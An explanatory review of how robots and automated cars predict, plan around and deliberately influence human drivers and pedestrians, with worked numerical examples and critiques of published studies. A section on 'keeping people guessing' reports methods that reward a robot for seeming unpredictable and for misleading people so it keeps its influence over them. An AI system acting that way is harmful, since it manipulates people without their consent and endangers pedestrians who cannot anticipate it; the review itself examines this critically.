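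Some predictors simulate everyone in short steps, so that each simulated person can respond to the robot's last move. Tolstaya and colleagues propose a "single-shot" model, which takes in the robot's whole future path and produces the other driver's path all at once, without simulating each step. The planner still has to run the predictor separately for each candidate plan, and the training data have to contain plans like the ones the robot is considering.

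Conditional prediction can still go wrong when the data contain many similar plans. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 encounters in which its car was planning to move into the next lane. In half of them, the driver in that lane was already slowing down before the car acted. The old policy merged in front of nine in ten of those drivers, but only one in ten of the others.

| Driver before the merge | Encounters | Made room when the car merged | Made room when it did not |
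|---|---|---|---|
| Already slowing | 500 | 450 of 450 | 50 of 50 |
| Not slowing | 500 | 20 of 50 | 45 of 450 |

Drivers made room in 94% of the encounters in which the car merged (470 of 500) and in 19% of those in which it did not (95 of 500). A conditional predictor that has no data on whether the driver was already slowing learns these two figures, so a merge appears to raise the chance that a driver makes room by 75 percentage points.

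Most of this difference exists because the old policy picked drivers who were going to make room anyway. If the car merged in front of all 1,000 drivers, 700 would make room. If it never merged, 550 would. The true effect of merging is 15 points. Causal inference distinguishes the two quantities by writing $do(\text{merge})$ for a merge that the robot makes whatever the driver is doing:

$$P(\text{room}\mid\text{merge}) = 0.94$$

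$$P(\text{room}\mid do(\text{merge})) = 0.5\times1 + 0.5\times0.4 = 0.70$$

Interventional prediction estimates the second quantity, which a planner needs when choosing whether to merge. A planner that relies on the first might merge in front of everyone based on a prediction that 6% of drivers won't make room, when in fact 30% won't. This is an endogenous shift. Retraining on the new logs would correct the figure, but the company would have collected those logs by cutting in front of drivers who did not intend to yield.

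A predictor given data on whether drivers are slowing can learn from the same logs that only 40% of those who aren't slowing make room. The problem is worst when the logs leave out something that influenced the old decisions. A human test driver may have merged because someone nodded or waved, which the sensors didn't record. Logs of the robot's own driving are better in this respect, since engineers know everything its software used to make the decision.

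If the old policy never merged in front of drivers who weren't slowing, the team cannot recover the 40% figure from its logs. The team would have to try such merges on a test track or in a simulator. On public roads, it could randomly vary something harmless, such as how early the car signals. Sadigh and colleagues' data don't have this problem because the cars around the driver they recorded followed precomputed routes, which could not depend on what the driver did. However, the data came from only one person.

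### When the plan gives away the outcome

A conditional predictor can also infer too much from the end of the robot's plan. In the logs, cars often completed a merge only because another driver had made room a second earlier, so a logged path that ends in a completed merge is evidence that the driver made room. When the planner proposes such a path, the predictor treats it as the same evidence, even though the driver hasn't reacted yet.

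Let $y_t$ be the driver's movement at step $t$, and $u_{1:T}$ the robot's plan from the first step to the last. A single-shot conditional predictor can use the whole plan at every step:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, u_{1:T})$$

An interventional predictor should use only the part of the plan that the driver could have seen by then:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, u_{1:t})$$

Both also take what happened before the plan begins as input. The second is correct only if that input includes everything that influenced both the robot and the driver.

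Engineers can check for this error by changing only the last second of a plan. The forecast for the first second should stay the same, unless the robot is already signalling what it will do later. Predictors that simulate the encounter step by step always pass this check if each simulated driver sees only what has happened so far. However, they take longer to run, and errors in early steps can affect later ones.

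### Predicting and planning together

Another approach is to model the robot's path and everyone else's as parts of one outcome. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation, and they developed a method called interacting Gaussian processes to do this. In simplified form, the probability of a set of paths is

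$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n) \propto \psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\; p(f_R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(f_i)$$

$p(f_i)$ is how likely person $i$ would be to take path $f_i$ if they were alone, and $p(f_R)$ is the same for the robot. The factor $\psi$ is small if any two paths come too close. In the corridor example, the most probable combination of paths would have someone move over slightly while the robot passes, and the robot would follow its own path from that combination.

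The computation needed grows quickly with the number of people. If the robot can pass each person on the left or the right, ten people allow 1,024 combinations, so practical methods can search only some of them.

The method can fail because it assigns a low probability to near-collisions without establishing who will prevent them. Models that learn joint outcomes from logs have a similar weakness. Suppose that in 1,000 contested merges the robot went first 600 times and the driver 400 times, without any collisions. A joint model learns that whenever the robot goes first, the driver waits. If the planner picks the outcome in which the robot goes first, it assumes the driver will wait. But some of the 400 drivers who went first might have kept going even if the robot had gone too.

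Waymo's combined predictor and planner is a joint method in commercial use. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* and call for training across modules and testing the whole system. They report that existing benchmarks evaluate prediction in isolation, and that a better predictor doesn't necessarily improve the system. The predictor that had learned the 94% figure would score well on a benchmark based on the 1,000 logged encounters, because that figure is correct for the logged merges.

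### When the driver is also trying to influence the robot

Fisac and colleagues object that modelling the human's actions as a best response to the robot's plan makes the human a pure follower. Real drivers may speed up to make the robot back off. In a game-theoretic model, each side chooses its actions with the other's in mind.

Suppose a robot and a driver both want to go first at a merge. Each gets 2 for going first, 1 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait and −10 if both go. Each does best to wait if the other goes, and to go if the other waits. Either one going first is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own choice, so the model alone can't predict which will happen. A planner that treats the driver as a follower always goes first, and if the driver also expects the robot to follow, both go and they collide.

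In a third equilibrium, each side goes with a probability of 2/13, or about 15%, so both go in about 2.4% of encounters. A realistic collision penalty would reduce that figure, but also make both sides wait more often. Soni and Fox's vehicle similarly left pedestrians unsure whether it would yield.

Solving such games takes a lot of computation, especially with several people and continuous choices of speed and steering. Engineers can reduce this by solving a simplified game over a longer period and using the result to guide a detailed plan for the next few moments. They also have to specify what people want and how well they reason. Most drivers don't work out an equilibrium before they merge, so a model that assumes they do may predict their actions less accurately than one fitted to recorded behaviour.

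### Using influence without depending on it

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, a method that combines a learned conditional predictor with a game used to prepare the robot for bad reactions. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for an object on a table that holds two mugs and two bottles. The simulated human prefers the type of object the robot isn't reaching for, and usually switches if both seem to be heading for the same type. The robot can therefore influence the human's choice by moving towards an object.

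In a reach-avoid game, the robot tries to reach a goal without a collision while an opponent tries to prevent this. The value $V$ of a situation $x$ satisfies

$$V(x)=\max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{l(x),\ \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H\in\mathcal{U}_H}V(x^+)\big\}\Big\}$$

where $g$ is positive in a collision, $l$ is zero or negative at the goal, and $x^+$ is the next situation. If $V$ is zero or negative, the robot can reach its goal safely whatever the opponent does within the set $\mathcal{U}_H$.

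The most cautious version puts every physically possible human movement in $\mathcal{U}_H$. In SLIDE, the predictor assigns probabilities to several possible human behaviours given the robot's plan, and $\mathcal{U}_H$ includes only movements from those that are sufficiently likely. The opponent may use any of these, including one in which the human refuses to switch. SLIDE also adds the predictor's current output to $x$, so that the plan allows for what the robot may learn as the human moves.

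Pandya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution. Training took 61 hours on one graphics card, compared with 28 hours for a version with marginal prediction and 5 hours for the most cautious version. They ran 1,000 trials with each planner, then tested SLIDE on two kinds of simulated people not in its training data. "Stubborn" people never change their goal, and "adversarial" people always go for the object the robot seems to be targeting.

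| Planner | Simulated person | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any physically possible movement | Influenceable | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| Marginal prediction | Influenceable | 1.5% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Influenceable | 1.9% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE | Stubborn | 1.8% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Adversarial | 3.8% | 1.9 s |

With influenceable people, SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the version with marginal prediction. The difference in collisions, 19 against 15, could easily be due to chance. Even the most cautious planner sometimes collided, so the trained networks are less safe than the equation implies.

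Much of the time saved may have come from predicting when people would carry on as they were, rather than from the robot's influence on them. Compared with marginal prediction, the conditional predictor reduced the range of movements the planner had to allow for by about a third overall, but by only about 6% around the moments when people changed their goal.

Stubborn people caused no more collisions than influenceable ones. In one trial, the robot tried to make a stubborn person switch to another object, then backed off and chose a different one itself. Pandya and colleagues suggest that SLIDE handled stubborn people well because it allows for every sufficiently likely behaviour instead of relying on a single forecast. The test was also fairly mild, because the predictor had been trained on a lot of behaviour that looked stubborn. In a held-out sample of its data, people were changing their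 goal, or within a step of doing so, at only 2,457 of 14,000 moments.

Adversarial people doubled the collision rate, an increase unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size. They did the opposite of what the predictor had learned, so the planner could leave their movements out of $\mathcal{U}_H$. SLIDE's safety therefore depends less on successfully influencing people than on the predictor assigning enough probability to what they do when the influence fails. A robot car using the same method would need a predictor that allows for drivers who don't make room, and enough space to abandon a merge when that happens.

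Pandya and colleagues did not report how the most cautious planner performed with adversarial people, so it isn't clear how many of the extra collisions came from relying on the predictor. They also say that a planner that simply trusts learned influence would be overconfident and collide, but they include no such planner in their results. They propose switching to the cautious planner when predictions turn out to be poor. Statistical guarantees would require calibrating the predictor, which they leave to future work.

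All the people in these trials were simulated, and the researchers chose the starting goals in the training data at random. The robot's choice of object therefore should not have depended on what the person was already doing, whereas the old policy's merges in the example did. A predictor trained on traffic logs would not have this advantage. The simulated people also began every trial with no memory of the robot, so they could not learn to stop giving way, unlike the drivers, who did so over the 36 encounters.

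## Modelling how people adapt across encounters

Unlike SLIDE's simulated people, real drivers and pedestrians remember earlier encounters. If a car merges in front of the same commuter every morning, its predictor needs a record of how that commuter has responded. Its planner also needs an estimate of how today's merge will affect the commuter's response tomorrow. Researchers usually represent how a person responds as a latent strategy.

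### Learning a strategy from past encounters

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, introduced a method called LILI ("Learning and Influencing Latent Intent"). In their motivating example, an automated car and a human driver have similar commutes and meet every day. The car slows down before roadworks to hold back the drivers behind it. The first time this happens, the human driver slows down too. But if the car had no visible reason to slow, the driver goes round it at the next encounter.

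LILI treats the strategy $z$ as fixed during an encounter and lets it change between encounters:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $z^i$ is the person's strategy in encounter $i$, $\tau^i$ is the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards in that encounter, and $f$ gives the probability of each possible next strategy. The robot never observes $z$. A neural network called the encoder turns the record of the last encounter into a short list of numbers, which a second network, the decoder, uses to predict what will happen to the robot in the next encounter. If the predictions are accurate, the list must contain the information the robot needs about the person's strategy.

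The robot then learns by trial and error how to use its estimate of $z$ to maximise its total reward over many encounters. Because its actions affect the next $z$, it learns to lead the other agent towards strategies that increase the robot's own reward, without any separate reward for doing so.

Xie and colleagues tested LILI on two robot arms playing air hockey, in which the striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last defended. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, a standard learning method without $z$ stopped 44%, and LILI stopped 91%. The blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left, and LILI drew 41% of shots to that side, compared with about a third for a version that also estimated $z$ but maximised the reward from each encounter separately.

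The full version of LILI was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people's shots were less precise. Xie and colleagues instead tested a version not trained to influence its opponent. Against one expert human player, it stopped 29 of 40 shots, while the standard method stopped 18. This suggests that tracking a person's strategy can help a robot, but it is not evidence that the robot can influence that strategy.

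Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, start from the difficulty of learning how someone's strategy changes. Their method, SILI, encourages the robot to stop it changing, by combining the reward for the task with a penalty for each change:

$$R = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z^{i}, z^{i-1})$$

Here, $d$ is the distance between the estimated strategies in consecutive encounters, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to stability. In Wang and colleagues' driving simulation, a fast robot car overtakes a slower car on a three-lane road with a hazard ahead in the middle lane. If the robot moves left early enough, the other driver moves right at the next encounter. Otherwise, the other driver cuts into the lane the robot last used. SILI learned to pass early on the left and was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions. Wang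 and colleagues did not test SILI with people, and they note that a robot cannot always stabilise the other side's strategy.

LILI and SILI assume that everyone changes strategy by the same rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops that assumption. Its encoder uses records of the last four encounters, instead of only the last one, to infer which rule the current partner follows. When the robot meets someone with an unfamiliar rule, it retrains the encoder and decoder but reuses movements it has already learned.

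In the RILI user study, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table and a participant stacked them. The robot could bring about its target order only by pushing some blocks closer than others. With RILI, it learned within 35 encounters to get people to build the right tower, and it did significantly better than with SILI. But the researchers had told the 18 participants which rule to follow, such as building from the top down, so the study tested whether the robot could work with a given rule, not how people change their own rules. The study also had only about three people for each combination of the three rules and two methods.

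### The unified framework

RILI lets a person's rule change, but it treats the change as something that simply happens. On a road, the robot may cause it by merging in front of the same driver again and again. The 2025 framework by Sagheb and colleagues includes that cause. It describes the person with three equations:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

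$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

In the first equation, the person's action $a_H$ depends on the physical situation $s$, such as the positions and speeds of the cars, and on their current strategy $z$, for example driving defensively. In the second, the strategy changes in response to what the robot and the person have just done. The parameters $\phi$ describe the rule for this change, for instance "slow down if the car merges". In the third, the rule itself changes, so after many merges the same driver may switch to "speed up if the car tries to merge". If each step $t$ is a moment within an encounter, the second equation describes reactions and the third describes adaptation.

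The robot has to choose actions that maximise its total reward over all encounters. It can observe $s$ but has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from what the person does, so the problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything the person remembers has to be part of $z$ or $\phi$.

To solve the problem, the robot keeps a belief, a probability for each possible combination of $z$ and $\phi$, and updates it after each of the person's actions. For every action it considers, it weighs the effect on the traffic now and on how the person will behave later. It also considers what the person's response would reveal, so it may inch forward just to find out what kind of driver is behind.

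Earlier methods are special cases of this framework in which $\phi$ cannot change. Setting $\phi^{t+1}=\phi^t$ gives the model in LILI, where a person changes strategy by a constant rule. These methods also replace the belief with a single best estimate of $z$ and $\phi$, and act as if the true values will become visible at the next step, so the robot has no reason to test people. RILI can revise its estimate after a person's rule has changed, but it does not account for the possibility that the robot's own actions changed the rule. The best-response models used for single encounters omit $\phi$ and set $z$ equal to the robot's planned actions, as though the driver could see the plan. In these models, nothing is hidden from the robot and the driver has no memory.

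### A driver who learns to compete

Suppose a robot car meets the same driver every morning where a slip road joins a motorway, and $\phi$ is whether that driver is yielding or competing. When the car pushes in, a yielding driver makes room 90% of the time and a competing driver 20% of the time. A successful merge scores 1 point and a blocked one scores −2. Pushing in therefore scores an average of 0.7 points with a yielding driver and −1.4 with a competing one.

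Each time the car pushes in, a yielding driver has a 20% chance of becoming a competing one, who keeps competing for as long as the car keeps pushing in. If the driver is yielding on the first morning, the expected reward on morning $n$ is

$$0.7\times0.8^{\,n-1} - 1.4\,(1-0.8^{\,n-1})$$

| Morning | Chance that the driver is still yielding | Expected points that morning | Expected total so far |
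|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 64% | −0.06 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 41% | −0.54 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 13% | −1.12 | −4.63 |

A planner that treats $\phi$ as fixed predicts a gain of 0.7 points every morning. This is correct on the first morning, but after ten mornings the planner has lost more than 4 points in total, instead of gaining the predicted 7.

Now suppose the car can also signal and wait for a gap. A yielding driver opens one half the time and a competing driver never does. The car gains 1 point if it gets a gap and 0 otherwise, so signalling is worth 0.5 points on average with a yielding driver and nothing with a competing one. Signalling never turns a yielding driver into a competing one, and each signal to a competing driver has a 10% chance of making them yield again.

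Two cars that both know whether a driver is yielding or competing can still choose differently. A car that considers only today's reward pushes in when the driver is yielding and signals when the driver is competing. In the long run, it meets a yielding driver on a third of mornings and averages 0.23 points. A car that also considers its effect on the driver always signals, and eventually averages 0.5 points.

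The second car does better only if the encounters continue. On the last morning, pushing in is worth more because it can't affect any later encounters. A planner that heavily discounts future rewards behaves as though the last morning were always close. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by having each agent maximise its long-run average reward, taking into account its effect on the policies the other agents eventually settle on.

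### Tests of the framework

Sagheb and colleagues first tested their framework on a simulated driver who usually responded to the robot car. If the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver began to take the initiative, and a crash made them defensive again. The car was meant to slow the driver down without a collision. Over 100 encounters, a car using the full framework slowed the driver more and crashed less than one using a best-response model. The test favoured the framework, because the two values of $\phi$ in the robot's model represented the same two roles the simulated driver switched between.

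A second set of simulations compared the framework with a latent-strategy method from the RILI line of work. The tasks were chasing someone round a circle, overtaking a car that changes lanes, and reaching for the same object as a partner. In all three tasks, the framework successfully influenced the 50 simulated people more often than the latent-strategy method did, over 100 encounters with each person.

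In the driving study, 20 people shared a simulated highway and intersection with an automated car. Each person had 30 encounters with each of three controllers in each setting, for a total of 180. The first controller used the best-response model that had lost its influence during the 36 earlier drives, the second added random noise to the first controller's actions, and the third used the full framework. As in the earlier drives, the car gained by slowing participants down.

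In both settings, participants made significantly less progress beside the framework's car than beside either of the other two. The framework's car had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway. In a survey, participants rated it harder to predict than the other two and said they had changed their own driving more because of it.

These results are encouraging for the framework, but they are weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The tests treat the 600 encounters with each controller in a setting as independent, although they came from 20 people. They also compare averages over all 30 encounters, so they do not directly show whether the car kept its influence throughout. Sagheb and colleagues give example drives in which the framework's car still crossed the intersection first after 30 encounters. Each encounter began as soon as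 the previous one ended, so even a clear result would cover a single session of driving, whereas a commuter would have months to work out what the car was doing.

### Keeping people guessing

In their 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues had suggested a simpler way for a robot to keep its influence, which was to make its behaviour harder to anticipate. They tried adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for movements unlike its earlier ones, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure about its aims. In the third version, the robot maximises

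$$R_R + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(b^{i+1})$$

where $R_R$ is its usual reward and $b^{i+1}$ is what the person will believe about its aims at the next encounter, for example whether it wants to avoid a collision. $\mathcal{H}$ is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when the person considers every possibility equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The 2025 paper arrives at the same method by simplifying its framework to look only one step ahead, with $\phi$ as the person's estimate of the robot's reward.

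In highway driving, this third version slowed all five types of simulated driver significantly more than the plain best-response car or the noisy one did. One type imitated how participants in the earlier 36-drive study drove in their first four highway drives, and another imitated how they drove in their last four.

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the idea with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone flew across their path. Each person encountered two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The best-response drone always backed off when a person came within a certain distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off late. It spent significantly less time in reverse than the best-response drone, which Sagheb and colleagues interpret as people yielding to it more consistently.

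Time in reverse is an awkward measure, though, because it depends on the drone's own rule for backing off as well as on what people do. A drone that sometimes waits longer before backing off might reverse less even if nobody yields more. Counting how often people stopped to let it pass would have been more direct. The main test also has 327 degrees of freedom, which implies 328 pairs of measurements, but 11 people with 25 encounters each would give 275. The best-response drone spent more time in reverse in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, as it would if people had learned when it would yield, but the difference was not statistically significant.

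The method has an obvious drawback for people who need to know what the robot will do. Roboticists normally try to make a robot's intentions clear. The 2022 paper acknowledges that it proposes the opposite and says that robots may "mislead" people to maintain influence. Suppose a drone backs off at two metres on some crossings and at one metre on others. Someone who wants to be sure of a safe crossing has to plan for one metre every time. A person who walks slowly or sees poorly has less chance to correct a wrong guess, so the unpredictability is probably worse for them.

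On a public road, the method would also require the car to bluff, which Millard-Ball thought an automated car could not do successfully. If he is right, pedestrians will stop doubting that the car will brake once they notice that it always does. Sometimes not braking would preserve their doubt but put them in danger. Soni and Fox could safely keep pedestrians unsure because their vehicle was so slow. An unpredictable car may also make pedestrians harder to predict, since people who can't tell what it will do may respond less consistently.

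### From one driver to a city

How many encounters a robot needs to identify $\phi$ depends on the information it starts with. In the slip-road example, suppose the car starts with equal probabilities that the driver is yielding or competing. One blocked merge raises the probability that they are competing to 89%, and a second raises it to 98%. Two encounters are enough because the car is given the only two possibilities and how each kind of driver behaves. But it gets this evidence by pushing in, which may turn a yielding driver into a competing one. Signalling avoids that risk but takes longer. Even ignoring the chance that the driver changes in the meantime, it takes five mornings in a row without a gap to raise the probability that they are competing to 97%.

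Learning how $\phi$ changes takes more data, because one driver may change only once. Suppose a driver starts competing after the car has pushed in for the third time. The probability of seeing this would be 12.8% if the chance of changing were 20% each time, and 12.5% if it were 50%. Data from one driver therefore can't show which rate is right, although the car would have to plan very differently for each.

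A robot that starts without a model of its partner needs even longer. Parekh and colleagues say that retraining RILI from scratch for a new partner can take thousands of encounters. At one encounter per working day, a thousand would take about four years. The 35 encounters in the tower study would take seven weeks, and that robot had already trained on simulated partners.

These methods also need a series of encounters with the same person. In RILI's simulations, the robot did not know when its partner changed, but the chance of a change was only 1% after each encounter, so its last four records almost always came from one partner. A robotaxi's last four encounters are usually with four strangers, and the same encoder would mix up their strategies. A company could recognise returning cars by their number plates, but not their drivers. To recognise pedestrians, it would need their faces or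 other personal features, and would have to keep a file on how each resident behaves in traffic. The LILI, RILI and unified-framework experiments did not face this problem because the researchers arranged who met the robot. People may also be unable to tell robotaxis apart. A driver's $\phi$ would then depend on the whole fleet's behaviour, and the cars would have to share their records.

The computation also grows with the number of people, because the unified framework needs a separate $z$ and $\phi$ for each person. Even if every driver is either yielding or competing, 20 drivers at a junction have over a million possible combinations of $\phi$. Sagheb and colleagues concede that solving the full problem becomes infeasible as people are added, and that it isn't yet clear which simplifications would be suitable.

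One possible simplification is to track only the share of yielding drivers in each district. In the slip-road example, pushing in gives a higher reward today than signalling if over 87.5% of drivers are yielding. The car can use this rule without recognising individual drivers, but it treats commuters who have met it a hundred times the same as visitors.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, show that if a team measures a robot's reward with a random sample of people, they can calculate a lower limit for its average reward with new people from the same population. The limit holds with a chosen probability, but this guarantee no longer holds if deployment changes how the population behaves. For example, a fleet of self-driving vehicles might change the habits of a city's residents after the team has tested it with a sample of them. The limit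 also applies only to average reward, so it does not rule out serious harm to a few people.

### Should robots steer people's habits?

Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots that move among people influence them whether or not anyone intends it, so engineers should model that influence in order to control it. Xie and colleagues give a safety reason for using it deliberately. In their roadworks example, the car first earns a driver's trust and then slows them gradually when there is danger ahead. Wang and colleagues add that steering people towards a stable convention, such as faster cars passing on the left, makes them easier to coordinate with. Influence can also protect a robot from exploitation. Cooper and colleagues found that most players stopped bullying their car when it retaliated.

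Sagheb and colleagues themselves supply some of the case against robots that influence people. They point out that recommendation systems can change people's long-term preferences, often to their detriment, and expect robots to have similar power as they become common. Yet their formal definition of influence leaves out the interests of the person influenced. A robot's policy is influential if it earns the robot more reward than its initial policy did and the person behaves differently as a result. In their driving study, the car succeeded by slowing down people who were earning points for progress, which left them worse off, apart from any collisions it prevented.

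Consent is also a problem. The participants in the drone and driving studies agreed in writing to take part, but nobody asks drivers or pedestrians on public roads for their consent. Fowler's experience with Waymos at his local crosswalk suggests that the way the cars drive can still leave these people worse off.

In the slip-road example, a company could also cause losses for its competitors. Pushing in on a yielding driver earns the car 0.2 points more than signalling would. But the driver has a 20% chance of starting to compete, and then takes ten more encounters on average to go back to yielding, even if every car signals. In each of those encounters, an automated car loses the 0.5 points it would have earned from a yielding driver, so the expected future loss from pushing in is 1 point. A company that ran all the automated cars would bear the whole loss and would choose to signal. A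 company with a tenth of them would lose only 0.1 points, so it would push in. Neither calculation includes the human drivers who meet the newly competitive driver.

One way to tell which kinds of influence are easier to defend is to ask what would happen if the company published its method. A convention of passing on the left would work better if everyone knew about it, while a car that influences people by seeming unpredictable would lose much of that influence if they learned that it was always going to stop.

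Using a model of adaptation only to predict people, as LILI's version without influence does, may not avoid the dispute, because a planner that ignores its effect on people still has one. In the slip-road example, the car that considered only today's reward left the driver competing on two mornings out of three, without planning to change anyone's habits. The car that planned for its effect on the driver kept them yielding, but only because yielding drivers earned it more points, so what a far-sighted robot teaches people depends on what its designers reward.

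## Updating the predictor from deployment data

People's behaviour will drift away from the data that any predictor learned from. To update the predictor, the team selects logs from the current release, mixes them with older data, retrains the predictor, tests it with the planner and releases it. The new version then produces its own logs. Wang and colleagues describe a similar cycle in their survey of motion prediction, and match the response to how long a shift lasts. The robot falls back on safe behaviour when something odd happens once, adapts during use to a temporary change, and stores unfamiliar data for the next round of training. This suits shifts that the robot did not cause, such as a snowstorm. If the robot's own driving has produced the unfamiliar behaviour, every step needs more care.

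### Recording which policy was running

Suppose 10 in 100 pedestrians step out in front of a car running version 1 of its software, and 30 in 100 when it runs version 2, which brakes earlier. If the training data contains equal numbers of encounters with each version, a predictor that doesn't take the version as an input will forecast 20 in 100 for both. As version 2 adds more logs, the pooled rate rises towards 30 in 100. An engineer could mistake this rise for pedestrians adapting over time, even though their response to version 2 hasn't changed since its first day.

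Each log should therefore record the versions of the predictor and planner, their settings, and the plan the car was following. A predictor that takes the car's motion as an input can account for much of the difference between versions, but not for what people expect of the car before it moves. To account for those expectations, the team needs to know which versions had driven on the same street earlier, and for how long. If the software varied something at random, such as when to signal, the log should include the probability of each choice. Engineers can then give an encounter a weight of ten if the car's choice had a one-in-ten probability.

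### Choosing which logs to use

A large fleet records more than anyone can label. The simplest filter keeps the encounters where the forecast was furthest from what happened, but many of those errors make no difference to the robot. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system for retraining self-driving software from its failures, defines the value of a log by its effect on driving:

$$G(e,\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{drive}}(\pi_{\Theta^+(e,\ell)}) - J_{\text{drive}}(\pi_{\Theta})\big]$$

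Here $e$ is a stretch of driving, $\ell$ is a new or corrected label for it, and $J_{\text{drive}}$ measures how well a policy drives. $\Theta$ is the current parameters and $\Theta^+$ is the parameters after training with that label. Calculating $G$ requires retraining, so in practice engineers rely on how severe the failure was, how well the data already cover the scene, how much the models disagree, and what labelling costs.

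Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, proposed a measure that a team can calculate from the log itself. It uses regret, the difference between the best decision in hindsight and the decision the robot made:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t = \max_{a}\,R(a,\hat a_H) - R(\hat a_R,\hat a_H)$$

Here $R$ is the planner's reward, $\hat a_R$ is what the robot did from time $t$, $\hat a_H$ is what the people around it did, and $a$ ranges over the robot's possible plans. If the robot wrongly predicts that a distant car will change lanes, but would have driven the same way with a correct prediction, its regret is zero.

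Rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the robot expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved sharply at an intersection. The regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore replace each reward with a probability:

$$P(a\mid \hat a_H) = \frac{e^{R(a,\hat a_H)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a',\hat a_H)}}$$

The generalised regret is the probability of the best plan minus that of the executed plan, and lies between 0 and 1. It was 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. The formula also works for planners that imitate recorded driving and have no explicit reward, as long as engineers can estimate how likely the planner was to choose each plan.

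The probabilities depend on how many good plans there were, so a crash can have lower regret when it was easier to avoid. Suppose a crash has a reward of −10 and every safe plan has a reward of 0. If there was one safe plan, the regret of crashing is almost 1. If there were ten, each has a probability of about 0.1, so the regret is only about 0.1. A team using this measure should therefore keep every collision, whatever its regret.

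### What fine-tuning on high-regret scenes achieved

Nakamura and colleagues trained a conditional predictor on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, and ran it with a planner in 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. They ranked the scenes by average regret and labelled the top 20 as failures. Ranking by prediction error instead gave a list that overlapped with this one by only 35%.

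They then set aside 20 scenes for testing, three of them with high regret, and fine-tuned the predictor on different selections from the other 76. The planner stayed the same throughout. These are the results on the three high-regret test scenes, averaged over three training runs:

| Scenes used for fine-tuning | Collision cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
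| 20 at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Fine-tuning on the 20 highest-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65%, about twice as much as fine-tuning on 20 random scenes. But both selections reduced regret by the same amount, and using all 76 scenes left less than a third of the collision cost. With only three test scenes, one unusual crash could account for much of the difference. The experiment supports selecting high-regret scenes when labelling or computing time is limited, but a team that can train on all the scenes should probably do so.

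The choice of training objective mattered at least as much. The original objective penalised any forecast in which another vehicle hit the robot, which teaches a predictor to expect that others will get out of the way. In a single run where the researchers kept this penalty during fine-tuning, the collision cost rose to 14.5, compared with 7.5 after they removed it. They explain that many high-regret scenes were collisions, so the penalty hindered learning from them.

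These tests ran in closed loop, so the simulated drivers could react when the updated robot moved differently, but they did not learn about the robot from one scene to the next. The researchers also calculated regret for a small wheeled robot meeting a real person, though they did not retrain that robot. Regret was 0.31 when a wrong forecast led to a collision and 0.05 when it made no difference.

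No one appears to have published a repeat of the fine-tuning experiment on a larger set of scenes. *Kairos* (2026), a model for controlling robots, applies a looser idea of regret. Its developers collect failures, recoveries, near misses and cases where the robot's forecast did not match what happened, and train the model to prefer the better outcomes. *DriveFoundry* also feeds prediction errors and driving failures back into training, but neither one tests Nakamura and colleagues' formula.

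### Weighing old data against new

If engineers train a neural network only on the latest logs, it can lose accuracy on situations it used to handle well. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on the whole archive avoids it, but takes more computation as the archive grows. Continual learning methods need less computation, and most of them store a small sample of old data and replay it alongside the new.

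In *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on eight locations in turn, including intersections, roundabouts and merges. Their method, Dual-LS, keeps two stores of old examples. One is a uniform random sample of everything seen so far, and the other favours examples that would change the network in different ways. Dual-LS reduced forgetting by up to 74%. For the first location, it needed 94% less memory than training on all the data at once, with little loss of accuracy. But errors on earlier locations tended to grow as the predictor learned new ones, and training on all the data at once was still the most accurate.

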